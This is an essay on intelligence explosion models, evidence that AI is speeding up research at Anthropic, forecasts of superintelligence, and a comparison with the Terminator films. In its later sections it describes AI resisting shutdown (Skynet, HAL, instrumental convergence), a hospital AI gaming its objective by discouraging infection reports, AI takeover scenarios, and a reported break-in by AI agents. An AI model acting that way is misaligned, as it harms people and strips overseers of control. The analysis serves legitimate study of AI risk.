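*L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.7, or about 1.62, times as fast. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage progress made by the same researchers by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

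Now suppose that AI does all the research. If *A* measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, a stock of compute *C* can run *C* × *A* artificial researchers. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If the supply of chips stays fixed, this is the original growth equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies percentage growth by 1.62 and divides it by 1.41, which leaves it 15% higher. If β is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling leaves percentage growth 13% lower.

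In this model, the number of artificial researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also put some effort into making each researcher more intelligent. But the model also assumes that λ stays constant as the number of researchers grows. If Trammell is right that researchers can divide up their work only so far at any one time, λ will fall as their number rises.

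### Applying the equation to chips and AI

The growth equation can show how strongly Thorstad's figures on chips count against an explosion. He uses them to criticise the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that each improvement might make the next one easier. Bostrom's model amounts to *r* = 2, and he supported it by supposing that computers had doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that research effort rose 18-fold, so Bostrom misread the history.

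Thorstad is right about the history, but correcting the mistake changes the model only slightly. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of λ to β of about 5, far above the 1 needed for an explosion. If λ is 1, *r* falls from 2 to about 1.8.

Each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. In the simplest speed explosion, computing speed reaches infinity after four years. If each doubling also took 14% more work than the last, it would take about 4.7 years. Bloom and colleagues counted research in several other ways and found that effort rose between 8-fold and 352-fold. These increases give ratios from about 7.3 down to 2.6, all above the threshold.

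A sceptic can still object that transistor counts do not measure intelligence, as Thorstad emphasises, and that chip research uses expensive equipment that AI designers could not multiply by copying themselves. Chips may also be unusually easy to improve. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen by 5.1% a year since the 1930s. If the economy's overall productivity grew by about 2% a year in that time, the ratio would be only 0.4. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is therefore compatible with either outcome, depending on whether AI research is more like chip research or research in the wider economy.

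The direct estimates for AI are close to the threshold of 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give figures for OpenAI from late 2022. Its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became three times more efficient each year. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, for a ratio of 0.96. When research was measured by the number of published papers, the central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but the margins of error were wide.

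Both methods miss some relevant research. OpenAI uses ideas from universities, and language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from work on images. Ho and Whitfill think university research has grown more slowly, so including it would raise the ratio. If the supply of chips did not grow, their correction for compute would bring all the central estimates below 1.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

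With the standard growth equation, any growth faster than exponential eventually reaches infinity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of raising *A* to a fixed power. He considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), in which progress can depend on capability in any way. The time to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

with the integral running from the starting level to infinity. It adds up the time each small gain takes. If the total is finite, *A* reaches infinity at that date, and if it is infinite, *A* never does.

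If dA/dt = A·log(A), percentage growth rises without limit, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of dA/(A·log(A)) is infinite, so *A* remains finite at every date. The logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. For example, if *A* starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, *A* grows to 100, then 10,000, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶. Kurzweil's formula for the price of computing has a similar shape. He preferred this kind of growth because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

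Few equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, but Ord argues that this becomes the normal case once the model accounts for the time each improvement takes.

### Improvement in rounds

Calculus treats AI as improving at every instant and using each tiny gain immediately. In practice, developers have to train or modify a system before it can help build the next one. Ord therefore lets capability rise in steps:

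Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose that f(A) = A² and *A* starts at 1. In the continuous equation, *A* reaches infinity at time 1. If improvement instead happens in rounds that each take one unit of time, *A* is 2 at time 1, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the next four rounds. *A* grows very fast, but it remains finite after any finite number of rounds because each round adds a finite amount.

*A* can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, so the generation time (the time one round takes) has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough to keep the total finite. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all the rounds fit into ten years. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length is Yampolskiy's harmonic series, which grows without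 limit. *A* then can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain in each round.

Ord concludes that reaching infinity depends almost entirely on shortening the rounds of improvement. The gains only have to add up without limit, so even gains of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would be enough if the rounds shortened fast enough.

He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could make them arbitrarily short. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. A system that only rewrote its scaffold would soon run out of improvements, because the model inside would stay the same.

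### A shortest possible round

Setting a minimum length for each round changes the speed explosion that Ord takes from Solomonoff, in which the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings go ahead as before:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ = 3.75 years

By then the machines are 16 times as fast as at the start. The next doubling would have taken six weeks, but it and every later one now take three months. Growth becomes exponential, with four doublings a year multiplying speed by 16, a rate far above any in the history of computing.

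The table shows the effect of other minimum times, assuming that doublings never become harder. A thousandfold gain takes 10 doublings and a millionfold gain takes 20.

| Shortest possible round | Annual growth settles at | Years to a thousandfold | Years to a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.6-fold | 15.5 | 30.5 |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 11 | 21 |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 5.25 | 7.75 |
| 1 week | 4.5 × 10¹⁵-fold | 4.03 | 4.22 |
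| no minimum | no limit | just under 4 | just under 4 |

If new hardware always takes about 18 months to become widely used, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips did, the explosion becomes steady growth of about 60% a year. If each round of improvement must take at least a week, a millionfold gain takes almost no longer than it would without that minimum. The practical argument is therefore about which parts of AI research can advance in short rounds, and how much those parts can improve on their own.

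### Phases and ceilings

Ord finds it plausible that each round would improve AI by a constant percentage until it neared a limit. An explosion would then go through four phases:

1. AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI does more of the work and the rounds become shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster than at the start.
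4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If ideas became harder to find, the percentage gain per round would fall and the third phase would be slower than exponential.

People often assume that an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and could lose a game that started from a bad enough position. Ord describes several lower ceilings that progress might meet first:

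- The resources within reach may run out. The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- Silicon chips may reach their best possible design while still far below what physics allows.
- Neural networks may do the same, even though some other kind of program could use the same chips better.
- The training data may lack information that nobody has written down, or that depends on a particular situation.
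- The first system may have a flaw that stops its line of successors early.

Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and an explosion would not necessarily produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine. But a limit on machine intelligence would help people keep control only if it were fairly close to the human level. Walsh accepts that there is no reason to think humans are near the limit, but sees little reason to think it is far above them.

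### The problem of measuring intelligence

All these models treat *A* as a number, but there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. Even if people could rank every AI system by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems were. Walsh acknowledges that this affects his definition of the singularity, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

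This weakens Thorstad's evidence from chess and Go, where players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one. If a program gains 40 points a year, its progress is linear when measured by rating but exponential when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent, which grow tenfold every ten years.

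Any score with a maximum, such as the accuracy of weather forecasts or protein predictions, raises the problem that Hutter illustrated with his chess program. A system whose accuracy rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% seems to be slowing down, although it makes a tenth as many mistakes each time. Ord points out that its average time between mistakes could even reach infinity, which would only mean that it was always right.

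Thorstad asked his opponents to name a measure of performance that has risen exponentially, and said no one had offered a plausible one. One candidate is the odds of winning implied by Elo ratings. Another is the time horizon reported by the research group METR, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Ord reports that time horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster. He warns against reading too much into them, because an AI that could complete every such task might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

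Changing the scale cannot make AI better at designing AI, so proponents cannot prove their case by choosing a measure that rises exponentially, nor can Thorstad prove his by choosing one that rises in a straight line. The choice matters less for whether *A* reaches infinity, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. But for growth that stays finite, a useful measure would have to show how much faster or better each AI system does research than the one before it.

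### What each side still has to show

Thorstad is right that a few gains cannot establish that growth will keep accelerating. Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically, since whether *A* reaches infinity depends on the whole curve. Even monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not show that *A* was heading for infinity. But for the same reason, Thorstad's evidence of falling productivity in chip and drug research does not show that AI research will slow down, particularly if the number of researchers grows with each improvement.

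The proponents' argument does not require growth to become infinite, or even its rate to keep rising. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and considers exponential growth often too slow to count as an explosion. If AI made the same process ten times faster, the thousandfold gain would take two years. Ord thinks a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous because it would fit a decade of progress into each year. He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of training take.

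## How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR, which reports AI time horizons, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, and that work done by AI accounted for most of the speedup. People still direct that work. The speedup could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time increase.

### Code written by Claude

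Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports figures from Anthropic's application to sell shares to the public, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

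Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be one line or a large set of changes, or say how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported a much lower figure, eight times as much code per engineer in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024, and warned that this overstated the productivity gain. If both figures counted the same thing, engineers' output grew more than fivefold in a single quarter. A change in the counting method may explain part of that increase.

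Even an accurate count of code would exaggerate the gain in research, because researchers also plan experiments and interpret the results. The CES formula for compute and labour can illustrate this. If ρ = 0 and code has a third of the weight in a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles the output (8^(1/3) = 2), and 45 times as much raises it about 3.6-fold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models and concluded that the eightfold figure implies a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

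Making researchers faster does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because their experiments still need chips. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's staff estimated in a poll that Claude had quadrupled their output. The company thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and guesses that researchers would have to work only about five times as fast. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight times. Whether a fourfold gain comes close to doubling AI progress therefore depends on how much a shortage of experiments slows researchers.

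### Research tasks led by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

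A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its own AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated that type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

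If the model overrates its own contribution, the result will be too high. The rise since February may also make Claude's improvement look more sudden than it was. If Claude was already collaborating on most tasks, a modest gain in reliability could have moved many of them into the "led" category at about the same time. The index also does not measure speed. People may still make the few decisions that determine whether a project succeeds, and a team that waits for those decisions will not go much faster.

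Anthropic has tested how well Claude chooses what to do next at a difficult point in a research project. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Progress on this test may matter more for an intelligence explosion than the amount of code AI writes, because research consists largely of such choices.

Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and only about 50 of these go to human reviewers, so Claude is supervised without a person reading everything it does.

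### Experiments and surveys

A controlled experiment should be more reliable than a company's records. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source programmers, choosing at random which of their tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

AI agents have improved greatly since then, and METR has found the experiment hard to repeat. METR (2026) explained in February that many programmers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not time tasks reliably when a programmer ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

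Surveys are easier to run, but they depend on the same kind of self-assessment that misled the programmers in 2025. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that the highest answers are exaggerated.

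### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. Outsiders can examine the benchmark-based argument but have to trust METR about the rest.

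That case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports as its main result that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

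METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other causes were probably more important in late 2025, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI still speeds up research mainly by helping people. According to a summary by Globaia, it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers report "signs of life".

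A doubling is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, measured against the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

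METR's finding counts against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck. If ρ were −1, the maximum speedup would be a doubling, so a speedup close to that would be surprising while people still do much of the work. With a ρ of −0.4, the maximum would be well above a doubling. The supply of chips also grew throughout the period, so the finding does not show what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply.

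A new training method has produced a similar acceleration before, without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A rise in benchmark scores is therefore not enough to establish what caused it, and METR's estimate of AI's share relies heavily on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

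### Time horizons

METR's time horizons give a longer record of AI's progress. METR pays programmers to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. Understanding AI gives the example of rewriting a financial program to run on a graphics chip, which takes a person about eight hours. The time horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for GPT-5 in 2025.

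Growth in the time horizon has sped up. The horizon used to double every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons* discusses a doubling every three and a half months, which multiplies it by almost 11 a year. The post warns that the faster pace may be temporary and that the tasks all involve coding, a skill AI companies have worked especially hard to improve.

A model with a three-hour horizon fails half of three-hour tasks, and most real work has less definite instructions and depends on knowledge of a particular company, so the horizon does not mean that the model can replace a programmer for three hours. The measure also becomes harder to extend as models improve, because METR needs tasks that the best models fail and people who can complete them. Testing a one-month horizon would mean paying people for months of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported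 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics provides evidence that does not depend on timing programmers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. AI was not just searching for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These results refute the claim, still common among sceptics in 2025, that language models can only retrieve and combine what people have already written.

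OpenAI's mathematics results are weaker evidence that AI can run a research programme in AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch reported the same month that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the total. That is an excellent result in mathematics, where a failed attempt wastes little and a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language. The Xena Project found in November that about 45% of the papers came with code in such a language.

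If 9% of an AI researcher's new training methods worked, testing the other 91% would still require chips. Some of those methods would look good in a small model and fail in a large one. Mathematicians had also already chosen the problems and stated them exactly, whereas much of AI research is deciding which questions are worth an experiment. Automatic checking also helps in training, because developers can reward a model for every correct proof.

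This difference is smaller for some kinds of AI research. A computer can quickly check whether a new kernel gives the right answers and runs faster, or whether a change reduces a small model's errors. AI will probably take over this work before it takes over choosing research directions. Software could then improve rapidly for a time, even if people still had to make the larger decisions.

### Forecasts of superintelligence

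The earliest dates for superintelligence come from assuming that the speed-up will compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote on November 6 that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

A simplified calculation, not Cotra's own model, shows how such a date can arise. Suppose that in the year to October 2026 AI advanced as much as it would have in *s* years at the old rate, and that each further advance of the same size takes 1/*s* as long as the one before. These later steps take 1/*s*, 1/*s*², 1/*s*³, … years, which adds up to 1/(*s* − 1) years.

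| Pace over the past year (earlier pace = 1) | Basis in METR's analysis | Years until progress would become infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | lowest alternative estimate | 10 |
| 1.4 | models from all developers | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | main estimate | 1.1 |
| 2.9 | highest alternative estimate | 0.5 |

Progress would not really become infinite, because rounds of improvement cannot become arbitrarily short. Even if the compounding assumption is right, the result ranges from six months to ten years across METR's estimates.

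Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on AI's share of the work. Todd projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz expects such rapid progress to go very badly, but notes that governments or companies could stop it and that the estimates might be wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2025 that he expected to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. All these dates are for automating research, which would lead to superintelligence only if progress then kept accelerating.

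In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects full automation much sooner than he did, because AI is already better at research than he had realised. He has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately, and considers one "far from inevitable", because compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, which AI researchers could not build without more chips.

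Hardware sceptics give much later dates or none. Dettmers dismisses superintelligence altogether, and in January 2026 Hennessy tentatively estimated five to ten years, but only for AGI. Sceptics also point out that AI models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, which would be a serious weakness in research on unsolved problems. Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, once thought wildly early, now falls between the dates given by the two camps.

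Some researchers recently underestimated how much AI would speed up progress, which is some reason to take the early dates seriously. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's investigators had not expected a large acceleration either. But their underestimate of the first doubling is poor evidence about whether there will be a second.

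### Telling a lasting acceleration from a single jump

The pace of AI progress can double because of a new training method or a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research. After a one-off improvement such as a new training method, the pace should settle at its new level, as it did after April 2024. With a feedback loop, it should keep rising, to three times the old rate and then four. Another year of data would help tell which is happening, provided the benchmarks remain hard enough to distinguish the best models.

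Earlier in 2026 it was reasonable to suspect that the apparent acceleration was a single jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that much of it came from one model, Claude Mythos, which might have owed its abilities to an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's data weakens that explanation, because unreleased models also lie on the faster trend. The figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4, so it is unclear whether other developers are speeding up in the same way. If companies that use AI heavily in their research all speed up, a peculiarity of Anthropic's models or benchmarks is less likely to be the cause.

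How much each gain in AI capability speeds up further research matters more than AI's share of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9%, which was still short of the 15% that a self-sustaining acceleration requires. A rise past 15% would be a much better warning of an intelligence explosion than an increase in the share of code that Claude writes, which is already over 90% and can't rise much further.

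Delays in human work could make a lasting acceleration look temporary. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. Progress might jump again if AI took over the reviews, but faster reviews would make little difference if progress had stalled because experiments were waiting for chips. Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiments with compute budgets could help a company find out which bottleneck it faces.

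## The Terminator story compared with the singularity argument

Far more people have seen James Cameron's films *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) than have read Good or Chalmers, and journalists often use the films to explain AI risk. Many people who work on AI risk think the films mislead the public about why AI could be dangerous, but others think they get the main point right.

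### The plot of the first two films

In the first film, a soldier from the future explains how the war between people and machines began. The US military had given control of its defences to Skynet, a powerful new computer network connected to everything. Skynet became intelligent, concluded that all people were a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. A nuclear war killed most of the population. Skynet then used robots to hunt the survivors, some of whom it kept as slave labour. By 2029 John Connor's resistance has destroyed Skynet's defences. As a last resort, Skynet sends a Terminator, a robot assassin that looks human, back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother before he is born.

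The second film explains where Skynet came from. Cyberdyne recovers a damaged chip from the first Terminator and copies it to make a revolutionary processor. Cyberdyne's computers fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews, so Congress pays for Skynet and the military removes people from strategic decisions. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet attacks Russia, knowing that Russia will strike back at the United States, and three billion people die. Connor later reprograms a Terminator and sends it back in time to protect his younger self.

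### The image in the press and among the public

People have used the films' vocabulary to describe real events. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, report that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Two months later, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, discussed the long history of killer AI in cinema for the US broadcaster NPR. According to NPR's summary, such films now "feel more real than ever".

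People picture AI as helpful robots as well as hostile ones. Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction* cites a 2019 survey by the Allensbach institute, which found that the best-known AIs in Germany were the Terminator, a killer, and R2-D2, the helpful robot from *Star Wars*. Both have bodies and act as individuals.

The image also varies between countries. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) presents a review, written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, of why Western stories mostly show very aggressive machines like the Terminator, while Japanese fiction more often shows a friend or tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. This difference is good evidence that culture affects which machines people imagine, but it doesn't show which picture is more accurate.

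Cameron now treats his films as a warning, but the idea for the first one came to him in a dream, according to the BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*. "I warned you guys," he said in a late 2025 interview, reported in Ferguson and Freri's *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*. He was struggling to write a new Terminator story that would not be obsolete within a year. He had made a similar complaint to CNN that August, according to The Express Tribune's *Yesterday's fantasy, today's reality* (2025).

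He worries that countries in an arms race will connect AI to their weapons and nuclear command systems, as in the Terminator films. Separately, he worries about superintelligence itself, which he thinks rich people are competing to build first while society does too little to slow them down.

### The story and the argument side by side

The table compares the first two films with the usual argument that a singularity would be dangerous.

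| | The films | The singularity argument |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | The military gives Skynet control of its weapons | AI becomes far more capable than people and can gain power that nobody gave it |
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat | The AI has some goal that conflicts with human interests |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes self-aware shortly before it attacks | Not needed |
| Robot bodies | Needed to hunt survivors, but not to start the nuclear war | Not needed at first, since an AI could act through computers and people |
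| Speed | 25 days from going online to self-awareness | Usually months or years from human level to superintelligence |
| Can people fight back? | Yes, and they win after 32 years | Probably not, once the AI is far ahead |

The source of the AI's power matters most for preventing a disaster. In the second film, people could have stopped the nuclear attack by keeping the missiles under human control. That would not stop a system clever enough to break into other computers or persuade people to help it. The third film, released in 2003, is closer to the singularity argument on this point, because Skynet spreads across the internet disguised as a virus before it attacks.

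The films also make self-awareness a turning point. Chalmers's argument has no such moment, because he measures intelligence by what a system does. Someone who expects danger to begin when a machine "wakes up" might dismiss a system that shows no sign of consciousness but is already very good at pursuing a harmful goal.

### The case that the comparison misleads

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers machine consciousness irrelevant to the danger. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, an account of his BBC lectures, describes the problem as a machine that has ill-considered objectives and no way of detecting this. If a hospital told an AI to reduce the number of reported infections, the AI might find it easiest to discourage staff from reporting them. It would not need to dislike the patients, and a more capable system would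 be better at carrying out the same bad plan.

Other people who take AI risk seriously have objected to the films for this reason. *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, by the pseudonymous writer skluug (2022), quotes several of them before disagreeing. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk by making it sound ridiculous. The podcaster Sam Harris called the fear of spontaneously malicious robots a "cartoon fear". Eliezer Yudkowsky told Harris in 2018 that nobody on the sensible side of the argument expected computers to develop a desire to hurt people for no reason. He also complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI risk.

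The films may also lead people to expect AI to look like an armed robot and pay little attention to software that makes decisions in a hospital or a bank. The Royal Society (2017) pointed out that popular stories concentrate on human-like AI, whereas much real AI is spread through larger systems, where it helps doctors detect breast cancer, for example, or emergency services respond to floods.

Some sceptics reject the danger as well as the image. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* argues that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting urge to dominate others. This is a good objection to the idea that machines will fear death as animals do, but it is weaker against Russell's argument. A system without any instinct can still have a reason to keep running, because it cannot finish its task if it is switched off. AI safety researchers use the term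 instrumental convergence for the general pattern, in which systems with very different goals may seek the same means, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. The sceptics could still be right about particular systems if developers learn to build AI that does not resist being switched off.

In Prospect magazine, a reviewer of Russell's lectures wrote that the AI of the time was not obviously a forerunner of Skynet, since most of it did jobs such as translating text and recognising images. That was a reasonable description in 2021, but it fits the AI agents of 2026 much less well because they carry out long tasks with little supervision.

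### The case that the comparison is fair

According to skluug, both the films and the serious argument rest on the same two claims: people may create AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Neither claim depends on time travel. When people ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*, they want to know whether machines might really exterminate humanity, and skluug thinks the answer is yes.

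The complaint about hatred also misdescribes the films. In the first, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, and in the second, it attacks because they try to switch it off. This is instrumental convergence. skluug suggests that critics may be confusing Skynet with the machines in *The Matrix*, one of which makes an angry speech comparing humanity to a plague. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, also kills for practical reasons. It turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

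The second film supports this reading, because the Terminator that protects the young John Connor is the same kind of machine as the one that tried to kill his mother, with different instructions. Whether its strength is useful or deadly depends on its goal, which is close to Russell's point.

A more serious difference is that the films hardly show superintelligence. skluug describes the war as "a broadly fair fight", in which the machines never invent anything that leaves people helpless. The plot depends on people being able to fight back. skluug concludes that the real risk is worse than *The Terminator* in this respect.

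Many researchers also expect an AI catastrophe to develop differently from Skynet's sudden attack. In a *Vox* article, the journalist Dylan Matthews used two scenarios by Paul Christiano to argue that disaster would not look like the film. In the second scenario, AI systems seek influence, and human society comes to depend on them and breaks down when they fail. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant power over resources in general, including control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

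The rest of the dispute is about communication. skluug thinks people deny the resemblance to *The Terminator* mainly because they don't want to sound crazy, and that this backfires when they then describe machines wiping out humanity. Films can also win support for practical measures. Toby Ord has said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* caught the public's attention around the time that work on asteroid defence gained political backing, although he doubted that other risks could repeat this success.

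The writer Matthew Yglesias also defends the comparison, but explains why it often fails. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, he says he has seen both films dozens of times and knows how large a part AI alignment plays in them. Most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as a time-travelling android who gets into fights, so a speaker may have to explain the film before explaining the risk. The comparison may also help with a general audience but put off engineers and officials, who tend to prefer practical proposals.

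Skluug is right about the plot and the motive. But the resemblance is no evidence that the danger is likely, since a screenwriter can give a machine any abilities and goals the story needs.

### Skynet's own intelligence explosion

Skynet's learning between 4 and 29 August amounts to a small intelligence explosion if it was becoming more capable and not just collecting facts. A "geometric rate" means exponential growth, but the films never give the rate. Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold gain within a year, which takes about 17 doublings. To fit those into 25 days, Skynet would have needed one doubling every day and a half.

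Nobody could design, make and install new chips in that time, so Skynet must have improved its software on the computers it already had. The compute bottleneck therefore applies to the film. Any experiments Skynet ran would have competed with each other, and with the work of running the country's defences, for a fixed supply of computing power.

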